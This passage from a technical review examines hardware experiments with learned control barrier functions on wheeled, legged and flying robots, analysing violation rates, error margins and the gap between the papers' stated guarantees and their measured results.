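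Ohnishi and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a robot with this rule returns to the safe set after leaving it. They do not claim that it never leaves, and they consider violations inevitable when the robot starts without a model. The proof also gives no limit on how far outside the set the robot can go.

The experiment went roughly as the theory suggests. The brushbot stayed in the square most of the time. The four barrier functions went below zero at several points during exploration, but the robot came back before the violations became large. Some violations may have been deliberate, because the controller overrode the barriers and forced the robot to turn inwards whenever it got stuck. Ohnishi and colleagues don't separate these cases from failures of the model or give a count.

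Learning stopped after 300 seconds, and the brushbot drove to the centre within 16 steps, or about 5 seconds. Someone then pushed it away with a sweeper six times, and the plotted runs show it driving back.

To learn this fast, Ohnishi and colleagues had to simplify the model. They assumed that the brushbot's change in position depended only on its heading and the commands, and its change in heading only on the commands. They call this need to reduce the inputs a possible inherent limitation of their framework. The restriction is bigger than it looks, because a rough patch on the floor would break the first assumption.

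The square was also a limit on exploration rather than a wall, so the robot could leave it briefly without harm. This makes the brushbot well suited to testing learning from scratch, but the experiment is poor evidence about whether to do so near a hazard such as a staircase.

### Seven robots crossing for half an hour

The longest test on wheels also took place in the Robotarium. Its users submit programs remotely, and many of these contain no collision avoidance, so the laboratory runs a barrier filter underneath them. Because wheels slip and messages arrive late, Emam, Glotfelter and colleagues (2021) added learned error intervals to the filter in *Data-Driven Robust Barrier Functions for Safe, Long-Term Operation*.

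The robots have two driven wheels and are 12 centimetres across. For each pair of them, h is the squared distance between their centres minus the square of 12 centimetres. Data from the arena suggested that the model error grew with the size of the command, so the learned term scales with the command like a(x)·u above. Three Gaussian processes estimate how far the robot's actual motion departs from the commanded forward speed and turning rate. For each quantity, the filter uses the interval

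μ(x) ± 2σ(x)

where μ is the prediction and σ its standard deviation.

The barrier condition must hold for every error inside the intervals. Because the errors enter linearly, it is enough to check the extremes. Two robots with two commands each have four uncertain numbers, which gives 2⁴ = 16 combinations of extremes. Seven robots form 21 pairs, which gives 336 inequalities. The computer solved the program about 220 times per second on average.

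An error that scales with the command can be harmful when there are several robots, even though a robot that runs slow also approaches obstacles slowly. Suppose one robot is commanded to drive away at 10 centimetres per second and another follows at the same speed. The nominal model predicts a constant gap. If the leading robot manages only 8 centimetres per second while the follower holds 10, the gap shrinks by 2 centimetres every second. The Robotarium's filter makes this worse because it lets h fall at a rate proportional to h cubed. When h is only slightly below zero, the cube is tiny, so the filter requires the robots to separate only very slowly.

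Emam and colleagues created this situation on purpose in their first test by having the software multiply every command by 0.8 in one quarter of the arena. The robots drove to wherever the model was most uncertain, and the filter updated its intervals after every 50 new data points. Before the first 50, it used a wide preset interval. There were no violations.

They also checked the intervals in two corners of the arena, one inside the slow zone and one outside. The artificial error lay within the 95 per cent band for all three quantities. The central estimate for turning in the slow zone did not match the artificial error, most likely because the robot also had errors of its own. This is one of the few cases where at least part of the true error on a physical robot was known and could be compared with the learned interval.

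The second test compared a filter that used error intervals learned beforehand with one that used only the nominal model. Seven robots stood in a circle, and each had to drive to the opposite side, so all their paths crossed in the middle. They repeated this for 30 minutes with each filter.

With the intervals, the robots completed 42 manoeuvres without a violation. With the nominal model, they completed 82, but h went below zero repeatedly, first after five repetitions. Most violations happened when the robots were crowded near the centre. Emam and colleagues attribute the violations to network delays, wheel slip and errors in the model.

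No other group in this section reports as many as 42 manoeuvres without a violation. If the manoeuvres were independent, the true violation rate could still be as high as about 7 per cent per manoeuvre, at 95 per cent confidence. At the pace of the experiment, that would mean a violation roughly every ten minutes.

The learning filter cut throughput by about half. Part of the loss came from three manoeuvres that took unusually long, which Emam and colleagues attribute mainly to network delays. The filter also changed the commands more, with a mean squared change of 19.08 against 12.18. The researchers consider this comparison less reliable because the robots took different paths in the two runs.

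The filter with intervals had both a learned correction and an allowance for error, while the other filter had neither, so the experiment shows that the combination works but not how much of the result is due to learning. A filter that keeps the robots further apart will tolerate a late message better, whether or not its model has improved.

The width of the intervals also depends on the factor 2, which Emam and colleagues describe as a confidence parameter that the user picks. It corresponds to about 95 per cent for a normally distributed error at a single point. The margin is therefore tuned, as it is with any hand-picked β. Emam and colleagues say only that Gaussian processes give probabilistic guarantees.

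The robots had an advantage over a Segway, which falls over when it receives no command. They respond to speed commands and stand still when the command is zero, so stopping always satisfies the barrier condition as long as h isn't negative, whatever the intervals are. The filter can therefore be very cautious.

### A ground robot with a learned barrier

*ORN-CBF* offers a useful contrast, since its ground robot kept a fixed model of its motion and learned h instead. The robot sees its surroundings as a grid of free and occupied cells, and the software calculates the distance d(x) to the nearest obstacle from it. The barrier function is

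h(x) = d(x) − r(x)

where r(x) is the output of a neural network. It stands for the extra room the robot needs because it can't turn or stop at once.

*ORN-CBF* gets its training examples from the same kind of Hamilton–Jacobi calculation that produced the 2018 Segway's barrier. This calculation is too slow to repeat whenever the robot detects something new. A large network therefore processes each new grid once and sets the weights of a small network, which the filter can query many times before the next grid arrives.

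The last layer of the small network can only produce positive numbers, so h is never larger than d. A state inside an observed obstacle can therefore never count as safe, however badly the training went. The design guarantees this without any data. But the guarantee doesn't cover the more common danger, which is a state outside the obstacle from which a collision is unavoidable. A car that can't brake, has a turning radius of 2 metres and is heading straight for a long wall 1 metre away will hit the wall whatever it does. Yet if the network puts r at 0.5 metres, h is 0.5 and the state counts as safe.

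The guarantee also covers only obstacles that the robot has already observed. The robot must see far enough that an obstacle appearing at the edge of its view never makes its current state immediately unsafe. The method does not account for objects that suddenly emerge from behind others.

The filter had higher success rates than the methods it was compared with across simulations and hardware tests with the ground robot and a quadrotor. Success was measured by whether the robot finished the task, not by whether h stayed above zero. The two can differ, as in the hardware run in the 2026 thesis *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, where h dipped below zero without a collision. Because h is smaller than the distance to the obstacle, it can be negative while the robot still has some room.

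## What happened on legged robots?

The robots in the Robotarium could always satisfy the barrier condition by standing still. A legged robot mid-step usually can't, because it is already falling towards its next foothold. Legged robots are also harder to model than carts, since every step ends in an impact and the joints have friction that the equations of motion often leave out.

In an experiment with a biped, the barrier filter adjusted the joint torques directly. On a humanoid and a one-legged hopper, it adjusted the velocity command sent to an existing walking or hopping controller, so the error to learn was the difference between the commanded velocity and the robot's actual motion. Learning cut the biped's worst barrier violation by about four fifths but did not eliminate it. The humanoid and the hopper avoided their obstacles in the reported hardware runs, but neither research group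 says how many runs it made.

### A biped on stepping stones

In *Episodic Learning for Safe Bipedal Locomotion with Control Barrier Functions*, Csomay-Shanklin, Cosner and colleagues (2021) made a biped called AMBER-3M cross a row of stepping stones. They describe this as the first hardware demonstration of barrier functions as a safety method on a biped. AMBER-3M is 137 centimetres tall, weighs 22 kilograms and moves only in a vertical plane. It has motors at the hips and knees but none at the ankles, and its feet are points, so it can't balance on one leg and has to keep walking. The researchers gave the controller the stone positions in advance.

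The foot only has to be over the stone when it lands, but a barrier function has to apply throughout the step. The filter therefore uses a virtual stone that starts out very wide and shrinks to the width of the target stone. Let s be the progress of the step, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end, and R(s) half the width of the virtual stone. With O as the centre of the stone and F as the horizontal position of the swinging foot, the two barrier functions are

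h₁ = R(s) − (O − F)

h₂ = R(s) + (O − F)

h₁ is negative when the foot is too far back, and h₂ is negative when it is too far forward. At the end of a step onto an 8-centimetre stone, R is 4 centimetres. A foot 3 centimetres past the centre gives h₁ = 7 and h₂ = 1, and a foot 5 centimetres past the centre gives h₂ = −1.

The progress s depends on how far the hip has moved forward, not on elapsed time, so the virtual stone shrinks more slowly if the robot slows down. A separate constant sets how abruptly it shrinks. If nearly all the shrinking came at the end, the leg would have little time to correct course.

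Both barriers depend on the foot's position, while the motors produce torques, so the filter needs a higher-order condition.

Csomay-Shanklin and colleagues fitted a single error term per barrier, which depends only on the state. Taylor and colleagues had fitted two on the Segway, one that scales with the command and one that doesn't, but ordinary walking data vary the commands too little to separate the two. The episodes followed the same cycle as on the Segway, with networks of the same size. However, each fit used only the latest episode's data, and Csomay-Shanklin and colleagues didn't use trust weights to phase in the new filter.

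A learned correction that does not depend on the command is right only for the commands that the previous filter issued. When the cart whose drive runs 20 per cent fast is one metre from the line and k is 1 per second, the nominal filter allows 1 metre per second. The cart moves at 1.2, so the learned term for that position is −0.2. The next filter allows 0.8 metres per second, at which the error is only 0.16. Later filters allow 0.84, then 0.832, approaching the correct value of 0.833. If the drive ran at more than twice the commanded speed, the allowed speed would swing further from the correct value with every episode. Csomay-Shanklin and colleagues leave for future work the question of when their algorithm converges.

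In simulation, the researchers multiplied the inertia of every limb by ten without changing its mass, and left this change out of the filter's nominal model. The robot had to walk on stones 4 centimetres wide. Some arrangements of stones are impossible for this robot even if its feet land perfectly, so the researchers first generated one that it could walk. With the nominal model, the foot landed up to 2.0 centimetres outside a stone, and the robot fell. After three episodes of learning, the foot landed at most 0.3 centimetres outside a stone.

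They also simulated a filter that didn't learn and instead required the predicted rate of h to be higher by a fixed amount, like D for the cart. The feet stayed within the barriers, but the robot walked badly, with hard foot strikes and a torso that bent too far. The fixed amount has to cover the worst error of the whole walk, and the filter applies it even when the error is small or pushes the foot towards the stone. They did not run this filter on hardware.

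On the physical robot, the model error came from friction in the joints and from imperfect measurements of mass and inertia. The controller worked with stones 8 centimetres wide. The worst violation fell from 9.2 centimetres with the nominal model to 1.9 centimetres after two episodes of learning.

The physical stones were 10 centimetres wide, which left a margin of 1 centimetre on each side of the virtual stones for the remaining error. The worst violation, 1.9 centimetres, was larger than this margin. If it occurred at landing, the foot came down 0.9 centimetres past the edge of the physical stone. But photographs from the second episode show the robot crossing the stones, so the foot may have been outside the virtual stone in mid-swing, when it could do no harm. Csomay-Shanklin and colleagues say that the 2.0-centimetre violation in simulation occurred at foot placement, but they don't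 say when the hardware violation occurred.

The extra centimetre is a tuned margin in either case. Projection-to-state safety theory could turn a limit on the remaining error into a stone width, but nobody had such a limit before the robot walked. The improvement is large, and the researchers measured it directly on the barrier functions, which some of the wheeled experiments did not do. They report one figure for the worst violation before learning and one after, so it is unknown how much that violation varies between runs with the same filter.

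### A humanoid with a random error model

A humanoid has far more joints than AMBER-3M, and its walking controller is often a neural network whose inner workings the filter's designer doesn't know. It is simpler to leave that controller unchanged and filter the velocity commands it receives. *Layered Safety* (Yamaguchi, Bena and colleagues, 2026) uses this arrangement on quadrupeds and humanoids without learning any dynamics. Its safety guarantee assumes that the robot follows velocity commands accurately.

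Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *SHIELD*, learned how inaccurately a robot follows them. Their robot was a Unitree G1, a humanoid 1.32 metres tall that weighs about 40 kilograms and has 23 motorised joints. The nominal model treats it as a point with a heading that moves exactly as commanded, and the learned model adds an error d:

next position = current position + Δt·(u + d)

Here Δt is the length of a time step, and u consists of a forward speed, a sideways speed and a turning rate. The error d is random because the same command can produce slightly different motions depending on what the legs are doing.

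To learn d, Yang and colleagues recorded about six minutes of walking without obstacles for each of two controllers, the manufacturer's and one they had trained by reinforcement learning. They trained a conditional variational autoencoder, a neural network that generates random samples resembling its training data. Its inputs include the last four positions and commands, so its predictions can reflect delays in the robot's response. The average of the samples is the predicted error, and their spread measures the uncertainty of the prediction.

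The software first subtracts the average error from the command. If the robot tends to drift left at 5 centimetres per second, the software adds 5 centimetres per second to the right. A barrier filter then changes the corrected command if necessary.

#### A condition on the average

With a random error, no filter can be sure what h will be at the next step, so the condition applies to its expected value:

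expected next h ≥ q·h

where q is a number between 0 and 1. A higher q is more cautious. The brushbot's limit of a 10 per cent drop per step corresponds to q = 0.9, except that it had no average in it.

The barrier function itself is

h = L(1 − e^(−γd_obs))

where d_obs is the distance to the nearest obstacle after subtracting the radii of the obstacle and the robot. It rises steeply near the obstacle and flattens out further away. In their simulations, Yang and colleagues set L to 10 and γ to 0.5, with 100 steps per second. If q is 0.99 and there is no uncertainty, the robot may then approach at about 1.3 metres per second from a metre away and at 0.2 metres per second from 20 centimetres away.

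Uncertainty about the robot's next position makes the filter stricter. Because the barrier function h curves downwards, its average over the possible next positions is lower than its value at the average position. The filter subtracts an upper bound on this difference, which is proportional to the variance of the error in the direction of the obstacle. Sideways sway therefore doesn't make the filter stricter when a humanoid walks straight at an obstacle.

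The condition on the average guarantees very little by itself. Suppose h is 1, q is 0.9, and the next h is equally likely to be 1.9 or −0.1. The expected value is 0.9, so the command passes, but the robot leaves the safe set half the time. Bounding the probability of leaving the safe set also requires a limit on how much h can vary.

#### The probability that follows

Yang and colleagues use a theorem based on Freedman's inequality, a result about sums of random steps. It needs two limits that hold at every step: the variance of the next h is at most σ², and h never falls more than J below its expected value. If the robot starts at h₀ and the filter always satisfies the condition, the probability P of leaving the safe set within N steps obeys

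P ≤ e^(m/J) · (V/(V + mJ))^((V + mJ)/J²)

where m = q^N·h₀ and V = Nσ². The filter uses the formula in reverse. The user picks an acceptable P, and the computer solves for the q that achieves it.

For example, with h₀ = 1, σ = 0.1, J = 0.2 and N = 10, the formula gives an upper bound on the probability of 61 per cent when q = 0.9 and 7 per cent when q = 0.99. But if the robot starts closer to the obstacle, at h₀ = 0.1, the bound stays above 95 per cent for every q below 1. The formula therefore can't guarantee a low risk near the edge of the safe set, however cautious the filter is.

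The limit also covers only N steps. For longer runs, Yang and colleagues recalculate q after every N steps and add up the probabilities. In their simulations N was 10, or a tenth of a second. A limit of 1 per cent per tenth of a second adds up to 100 per cent after ten seconds, which rules nothing out. Keeping the total below 1 per cent for a minute would require a limit of about 0.0017 per cent per tenth of a second.

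Yang and colleagues set σ in the formula to the largest value in their recordings of the robot. They set J to twice the change in h that a single footstep can cause, arguing that even a falling robot only ends up a limited distance from where it should be. This argument is plausible. The six minutes of recordings are a weaker basis for σ, since the spread could be larger in conditions they didn't record, such as a slippery floor or a shove. The theorem also requires the true average of d, but the filter uses the network's estimate without allowing for error in it.

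The humanoid's situation differs from the theorem's in several other ways:

- The proof covers a single obstacle, and Yang and colleagues leave the case of several to future work.
- The prediction has no term for an obstacle's own motion. A pedestrian who walks towards the robot at 1 metre per second closes the gap by a centimetre at every step of a filter that runs 100 times a second, and d contains none of this.
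- On the robot, the learned average and spread are updated only 0.83 times a second, so one estimate serves for about 120 filter steps. At half a metre per second the robot walks 60 centimetres in that time.
- The equations in the paper include the average error in the predicted position, but the pseudocode leaves it out of the barrier condition. It isn't clear which version ran on the robot.

The result is a statistical bound whose assumptions nobody has checked for the physical robot. Two preset distances add to it. In the controlled tests, the filter treated each obstacle as a cylinder of radius 0.3 metres and kept a margin of 0.38 metres around the robot's centre of mass, so h reached zero when the robot's centre of mass was 0.68 metres from the obstacle's centre.

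#### Trials in simulation and on the robot

The simulation used a moving point with random disturbances instead of a humanoid. Yang and colleagues ran 100 trials of 2,000 steps and measured the share of all steps at which h was below zero. This share was well below the chosen P, and a higher P let the point travel further.

This comparison is lenient, because P limits the chance of leaving the safe set at any point in a window, while the count measures how much time was spent outside it. If each of the 100 trials had a violation lasting 20 steps, the count would be 1 per cent, even though no trial stayed safe throughout.

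In the hardware tests, the G1 located obstacles with its own lidar and followed a path from a standard planning algorithm. Success meant passing the obstacles without touching them. With one obstacle and no filter, the robot didn't fully avoid the obstacle because it strayed from the planned path. A barrier filter without the learned error either let the robot collide or made it so cautious that it took almost twice as long to reach the goal. When the filter included the learned error, the robot fully avoided the obstacle. Yang and colleagues report similar behaviour with several obstacles.

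In outdoor tests, a person with a joystick either steered the robot straight at pedestrians or let it stand until someone came too close. The robot avoided the pedestrians in the runs shown.

None of these tests has a reported trial count, contact count or value of P, so they can't confirm or refute a stated probability. They do show that six minutes of data are enough for a filter that runs on a full-sized walking robot and visibly changes its behaviour. The comparison with the plain filter is also somewhat informative, because that filter failed in both directions, presumably at different settings. It would be more convincing if we knew how many settings the researchers had tried.

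### A hopper that learned in simulation

ARCHER is a robot with one springy leg and three flywheels that tilt its body. It can change its horizontal speed only while its foot is on the ground. A filter model in which the robot follows velocity commands immediately is therefore wrong for most of each hop.

Suppose the cart's drive approaches the commanded speed gradually, with a time constant of one second, while the filter assumes that it responds at once. The cart starts at rest one metre from the line, k is 1 per second, and the ordinary controller keeps commanding full speed. The cart overshoots the line by 16 centimetres. Raising the lower bound on the predicted h' by 0.14 metres per second at all times would prevent this, but the cart would come to rest 14 centimetres short of the line. A correction that grows with the cart's speed could brake it early and still let it creep up to the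 line.

Compton, Cohen and Ames (2024), in *Learning for Layered Safety-Critical Control with Predictive Control Barrier Functions*, compute a correction of this kind. Their filter requires

predicted h' ≥ −kh + δ(x)

where δ(x) is never negative and depends on the robot's full state, including its tilt and whether it is in the air. Ideally, δ(x) is the smallest number that keeps the real robot within the barrier condition from then on. The projected disturbance on AMBER-3M described errors in past runs, whereas δ(x) comes from predicting what the robot will do next.

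The calculation for one state starts with δ at zero. The computer simulates the full robot, including its hopping controller and the filter, a short time ahead. It finds the moment when the barrier condition fails by the most and raises δ in proportion to that shortfall. If the condition holds with a margin, it lowers δ. It repeats these steps until δ settles.

This takes too long to do properly while the robot is hopping, so Compton and colleagues trained a neural network to predict the answer directly. They repeatedly ran many simulated hoppers in parallel, calculated the shortfalls and fitted the network to the adjusted values of δ. The training loss penalizes an underestimate of δ more than an overestimate of the same size. If the penalty were nine times as large, for instance, training would push the network toward a value that covers nine tenths of the simulated cases.

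The physical ARCHER follows commands less accurately than the simulated one, mainly because nobody knows exactly where its centre of mass is. Compton and colleagues therefore randomly shifted the simulated hoppers' centres of mass. Together with the lopsided training, this biases the network towards the more difficult robots in the collection.

In some states no correction helps, such as when the robot is too close to an obstacle and moving too fast. The ideal δ is infinite there, and a network can't learn a sudden jump to infinity. In a simple simulated example, the researchers capped δ at 5, and the learned version was slightly too cautious around the edge of the region.

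They tested three filters on the physical hopper, which had to reach a target point among obstacles:

| Filter | Source of δ | Updates of δ | Result on hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | None | None | h fell below zero several times |
| Predictive | Simulation during the run | About 5 per second | h stayed at or above zero |
| Learned | Network trained in simulation | 100 per second | h stayed at or above zero |

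The network's δ rose while the hopper was in the air and couldn't change its speed, and dropped sharply when the foot touched the ground. At 5 updates a second, the predictive filter missed this pattern. Its δ also converged slowly, because the computer made only one adjustment per update.

Both filters kept the hopper safe, so the experiment shows that a network can replace the slow calculation, but not that the learned filter is safer. Replacing it would matter more for a robot that is harder to simulate or for moving obstacles. The predictive filter's success also suggests that a δ that barely changes during a hop was enough for this course. A constant δ might have done equally well, but the researchers didn't report a hardware run with one.

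Compton and colleagues prove that the robot stays safe if δ is exact and the simulated robot behaves like the real one. Neither condition holds on hardware. There, the margin depends on how widely they shifted the simulated centres of mass and how heavily they penalised underestimates, and they don't report a measurement that ties these choices to the physical robot. The margin is therefore tuned, although it took a great deal of computation to produce. They describe one run per filter.

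Unlike the experiments on AMBER-3M and the G1, the hopper experiment used no training data from the physical robot. The robot therefore doesn't have to violate its barriers to learn. But the method can't learn an effect that the simulator leaves out altogether, such as a soft floor.

### A quadruped with a learned barrier

*Winning a Won Game* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) also used training in simulation, but to learn the barrier function instead of a correction to the dynamics. A four-legged Unitree Go2 had to jump across a 25-centimetre gap, land safely and stay upright afterwards. Writing a suitable h by hand would be very hard, because a robot that approaches too slowly can no longer make the jump, even though it may still be standing safely on the near side.

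The filter uses one learned function to estimate whether the robot can still reach a safe landing, then switches after the landing to a second learned function that estimates whether the robot can remain safe. The ordinary controller only makes the robot walk towards the far side, so the filter produces the crouch and the jump.

In 1,000 simulated episodes, a network trained to make the robot fail pushed it with forces of up to 30 newtons. The robot crossed and stayed safe in 86.9 per cent of the episodes. A filter trained only to avoid failures had almost the same safety rate, 85.6 per cent, but the robot reached the far side in fewer than 1 per cent of the episodes. With a filter trained to reach the far side but not to remain safe there, 63.3 per cent of the jumps succeeded.

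Failure in about one episode in eight is a high rate for a barrier filter. The paper's theorem covers every disturbance within the assumed limits, but only if the two functions are exact. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't automatically extend to learned functions.

The hardware evidence is a sequence of photographs of one successful jump. A robot that failed half of its attempts could easily have produced the same photographs.

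## What happened on quadrotors?

The air around a quadrotor is harder to predict than a floor, though a quadrotor has no footsteps or impacts to model. Its rotors push only along its own vertical axis, so it must tilt before it can accelerate sideways, and a gust keeps moving it while it tilts. Filter designers often ignore the tilting and treat the quadrotor as a point that takes acceleration commands. The learned term then has to correct for the wind and whatever the simple model leaves out.

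In the main experiment, a 38-gram quadrotor flew past two obstacles in wind, using a filter that combined a learned residual with a limit on the residual's error. The barrier function h was below zero for 0.4 to 1.4 per cent of the flight time, depending on how much data the network had. A larger drone recovered from free fall while carrying a swinging load, and no violations were reported.

### Wind without an error limit

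Pan and colleagues made the first flights in wind in 2025, and treated the learned residual as exact. They placed a tower fan beside a Crazyflie quadrotor. The fan produced a turbulent stream about 55 centimetres wide at 18 kilometres per hour. The ordinary controller had to follow a circle of radius 0.8 metres, while the filter had to keep the quadrotor at least 1 metre from the circle's centre. The whole circle was therefore outside the safe set, so the filter had to hold the quadrotor at the edge of that set for the entire flight.

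The barrier function was

h = r² − 1

where r is the distance from the centre in metres. The results are averages over ten trials, and they cover only the two eighths of the circle where the wind had the most effect. The network that learned during the flight had h below zero 35.3 per cent of the time, slightly worse than the 31.1 per cent of a filter that used only the nominal model. Its average lowest h was also worse, at −0.55 against −0.34, which corresponds to 33 centimetres inside the forbidden circle instead of 19. A network that had trained beforehand on 350 seconds of flight did better, with 15.9 per cent and a lowest h of −0.24, or 13 centimetres.

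A robot held at h = 0 with small, unbiased errors would be on the unsafe side about half the time, even if it never crossed the boundary by more than a millimetre, so the percentages are less serious than they seem. But 33 centimetres is a large error for a quadrotor this small.

The online network did improve with time. After the first minute, its average distance from the edge of the forbidden circle was 4.3 centimetres, against 8.3 centimetres without learning. This average counts positions on both sides of the edge, so it measures how closely the quadrotor followed the edge, not how often it stayed outside the circle. Pan and colleagues don't give a violation rate for the later part of the flights. They say the quadrotor kept a safe distance from the obstacle, but the table doesn't support this. They name probabilistic guarantees as future work.

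### Three loops at different speeds

*Neural Barriers* adds the missing error limit. Training a network takes much longer than one control step, so Pan and colleagues run three loops side by side:

- The filter runs 100 times a second. It takes the latest network and the latest error limit D, and it looks for the nearest command that meets the higher-order condition for every residual within D of the network's prediction.
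- Ten times a second, weighted conformal prediction recalculates D from the current network's recent errors. The buffer holds up to 120 samples, or about one second of flight, and the software empties it whenever a new network arrives, so that D never depends on data from that network's own training.
- The network gets an update twice a second. In the flights, the training data covered up to the last 60 seconds.

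These are the design rates. On the real quadrotor, the controller ran 120 steps per second and the radio sent 100 commands per second.

The worst case in the first loop is easy to compute because the residual doesn't multiply the command, so the uncertainty only shifts the limit in the quadratic program. For an error in acceleration, the filter requires between D and about 1.4D of extra acceleration away from the obstacle. The amount depends on direction because D applies separately to each coordinate.

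To train the network, the computer starts from a measured state, integrates the nominal equations plus the learned term up to the next measurement, and adjusts the network to reduce the difference between the predicted and measured states. Unlike Taylor and colleagues' method on the Segway, this doesn't require a numerical derivative of h. The learned term is a weighted sum of three small networks, with less weight on the older ones. Each update replaces the oldest network with a new one, so a single poor fit doesn't change the whole model at once.

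The middle loop is meant to protect the quadrotor while the network is out of date. Suppose the buffer is full, all samples have equal weight, and the wind suddenly makes every new error larger. With a 90 per cent limit, D rises once 12 of the 120 samples are new, which takes 0.1 seconds. A 60 per cent limit would need 48 new samples, or 0.4 seconds. A higher coverage level therefore makes the filter react faster as well as more cautious. Even at 90 per cent, the total delay is 0.2 seconds if the next recalculation is another 0.1 seconds away. In that time, an unexpected acceleration of 1 metre per second squared moves the quadrotor 2 centimetres and leaves it drifting at 20 centimetres per second.

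### A figure-eight past two obstacles

For the new flights, three box fans in a row produced a wind of 7.6 metres per second (27 kilometres per hour) over a much larger area. The quadrotor had to fly a figure-eight 4.8 metres long at a height of 0.7 metres, completing a lap every 25 seconds. The two obstacles, one inside each loop, had centres 3 metres apart, and the filter had to keep the quadrotor at least 1 metre horizontally from each centre. The commanded path came within about 0.8 metres of the centres, so the filter had to intervene on every lap.

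Pan and colleagues compared two versions that learned only during the flight. "Online 500" started training after 500 samples (about 4 seconds), and "Online 2400" after 2,400 samples (20 seconds). They also tested a network trained in advance in two stages. In stage 1, it learned from a 150-second flight with a filter that had no learned model. In stage 2, it trained further on another 150-second flight, this time with the stage 1 network in the filter.

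The baselines were a robust filter and two adaptive filters. During the flight, the robust filter estimates a limit on the size of the residual, rather than predicting the residual itself, and always assumes the worst case within that limit. The adaptive filters treat the residual as a known matrix multiplied by a few unknown constants, which they estimate. The matrix depended on the quadrotor's position in one adaptive filter and was fixed in the other.

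The table gives averages over five trials per filter:

| Filter | Lowest h | Time with h below zero | Distance from the safety boundary | The same, after settling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust, no wind | 0.07 | 0.00% | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Robust | 0.02 | 0.06% | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| Adaptive, position-dependent matrix | −0.11 | 53.14% | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Adaptive, fixed matrix | −0.14 | 53.01% | 0.06 | 0.06 |
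| Online 500 | −0.23 | 1.43% | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Online 2400 | −0.01 | 0.38% | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Pre-trained, stage 1 | −0.03 | 0.41% | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Pre-trained, stage 2 | −0.05 | 1.38% | 0.12 | 0.12 |

The distances are presumably in metres. If h is again the squared distance minus 1, as the paper's simulation section suggests, a lowest h of −0.23 means Online 500 came about 12 centimetres too close. By the same calculation, Online 2400 came half a centimetre too close, and the pre-trained network came 1.5 centimetres too close in stage 1 and 2.5 in stage 2. In a 150-second flight, 0.38 per cent of the time is a little over half a second, and 1.43 per cent is about two seconds.

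The first column averages the lowest values from five flights, so it can hide violations. The robust filter's entry is positive, but the filter spent 0.06 per cent of the time in violation, so at least one of its flights dipped below zero. Each filter's worst flight must have been at least as bad as the average shown, but Pan and colleagues don't report those lowest values for individual flights. The distance columns apparently count positions inside the boundary as positive too. The adaptive filters' 0.06 is therefore not a good result, since those quadrotors spent more than half the flight on the wrong side.

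The learned filters did clearly better than the adaptive filters, which couldn't represent wind that changes across the room. Compared with the robust filter, the learned filters flew roughly 10 to 15 centimetres closer to the boundary but spent more time beyond it.

Stage 2 followed the logic of episodic learning, using fresh data from the corrected filter. The quadrotor flew closer to the boundary, but the time in violation rose from 0.41 to 1.38 per cent, which is a little discouraging. With five trials per filter and no reported spread, the increase may be chance. A better fit may also have made D smaller and left less room for the remaining errors.

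### The claim of safety at all times

Pan and colleagues write in their abstract that their approach "guarantees safety at all time" under unknown, time-varying disturbances. Taken literally, this claim is false, because all four learned versions in their table have a negative average lowest h. Two sentences later, they make the weaker claim that safety is guaranteed with a probability bound under smoothness assumptions. In the body of the paper, they repeatedly equate this probability with the coverage level of the conformal interval.

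Pan and colleagues set the coverage level to 0.6 in the simulations, because higher values made the simulated robot too cautious at the start, and to 0.9 on the real quadrotor, to prevent collisions. A user may choose any coverage level, but choosing it based on how the robot behaves makes it work like a tuned margin.

Each of the four learned versions had a violation in at least one of its five flights. If every flight independently had a 90 per cent chance of staying safe, the probability of this result would be under 3 per cent. This is a rough test with few flights, but it is evidence against interpreting 0.9 as the probability of a safe flight.

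A conformal limit covers only one prediction at a time, so it never guaranteed coverage for a whole flight. A 150-second flight at 120 steps per second contains 18,000 steps, and 90 per cent coverage allows the true residual to lie outside the interval in 1,800 of them. One way to keep the chance of any miss during the flight to at most 10 per cent is to make the chances for the individual steps add up to no more than that, which allows each step a failure probability of at most 1 in 180,000. A conformal limit that strict needs about 180,000 calibration errors, or 25 minutes of data from one unchanged network, but the buffer holds only one second.

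Yet a missed interval is often harmless. In the simulations of the online version, the true residual was outside the interval between 33 and 43 per cent of the time, and h stayed above zero in every reported setting. There are several reasons for this:

- The quadrotor may be far enough from the obstacle that the filter isn't restricting it.
- The unexpected force may push it away from the obstacle.
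- A miss counts even if only one coordinate is outside its limit, for example the vertical one, which hardly matters for a horizontal distance.
- A short miss near the boundary may end before it has used up the remaining distance.

The coverage level is therefore a poor predictor of safety. It apparently overstated the chance of an entirely safe flight here, but understated it in the simulations, where no violations were observed at 60 per cent coverage.

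In simulation, coverage also stayed below its target for about the first 10 seconds of data. Pan and colleagues report no coverage figure for the flights, where the true residual is unknown. However, Online 2400's prediction closely matched the measured residual from about 35 seconds into the flight.

### The bound that flew

Conformal prediction needs the network's past errors, which can't be calculated without the true residual, and no sensor measures that. Pan and colleagues propose two ways around this.

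The simpler one estimates the residual by finite differences. The computer subtracts one measured state from the next, divides by the time between them and subtracts what the nominal model predicted. Treating the result as the correct answer gives

D = the weighted 90 per cent limit on |predicted residual − estimated residual|

Pan and colleagues used this bound in flight. It limits the distance from an estimate, and they acknowledge that its validity depends on how good that estimate is.

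On a small quadrotor the estimate is noisy. At 120 measurements per second, an error of 1 centimetre per second in one velocity measurement becomes an error of 1.2 metres per second squared in the residual. The researchers therefore smoothed both the estimated and the predicted residual with a Kalman filter. This was sensible, but smoothing also removes fast gusts from both signals, a loss the conformal theorem doesn't cover, so D may understate the errors the quadrotor experienced.

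The other bound avoids the estimate. It starts from q, a limit on how far the predicted state is from the measured one, and uses Lipschitz constants, which are limits on how fast a function can change. The error in the residual is then at most

½(L_h·l_h + L_t·l_t) + (L_h + 2)q

where L_h and L_t are the Lipschitz constants of the learned and the true residual with respect to the state, and l_h and l_t those of the predicted and the true path with respect to time. The idea behind the proof is that a large error in the residual can't disappear instantly. It would persist long enough to push the predicted path visibly away from the true one, so if the paths stay close, the error must be small.

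The paper's theorem is about this second bound, which the flights did not use. Its constants weren't measured for the wind either. The design of the network limits L_h, and the speeds and accelerations can be estimated from experiments. But L_t describes how sharply the wind changes from place to place, and Pan and colleagues give no value for it in the room with the fans. They knew L_t in simulation because they had written the disturbance themselves.

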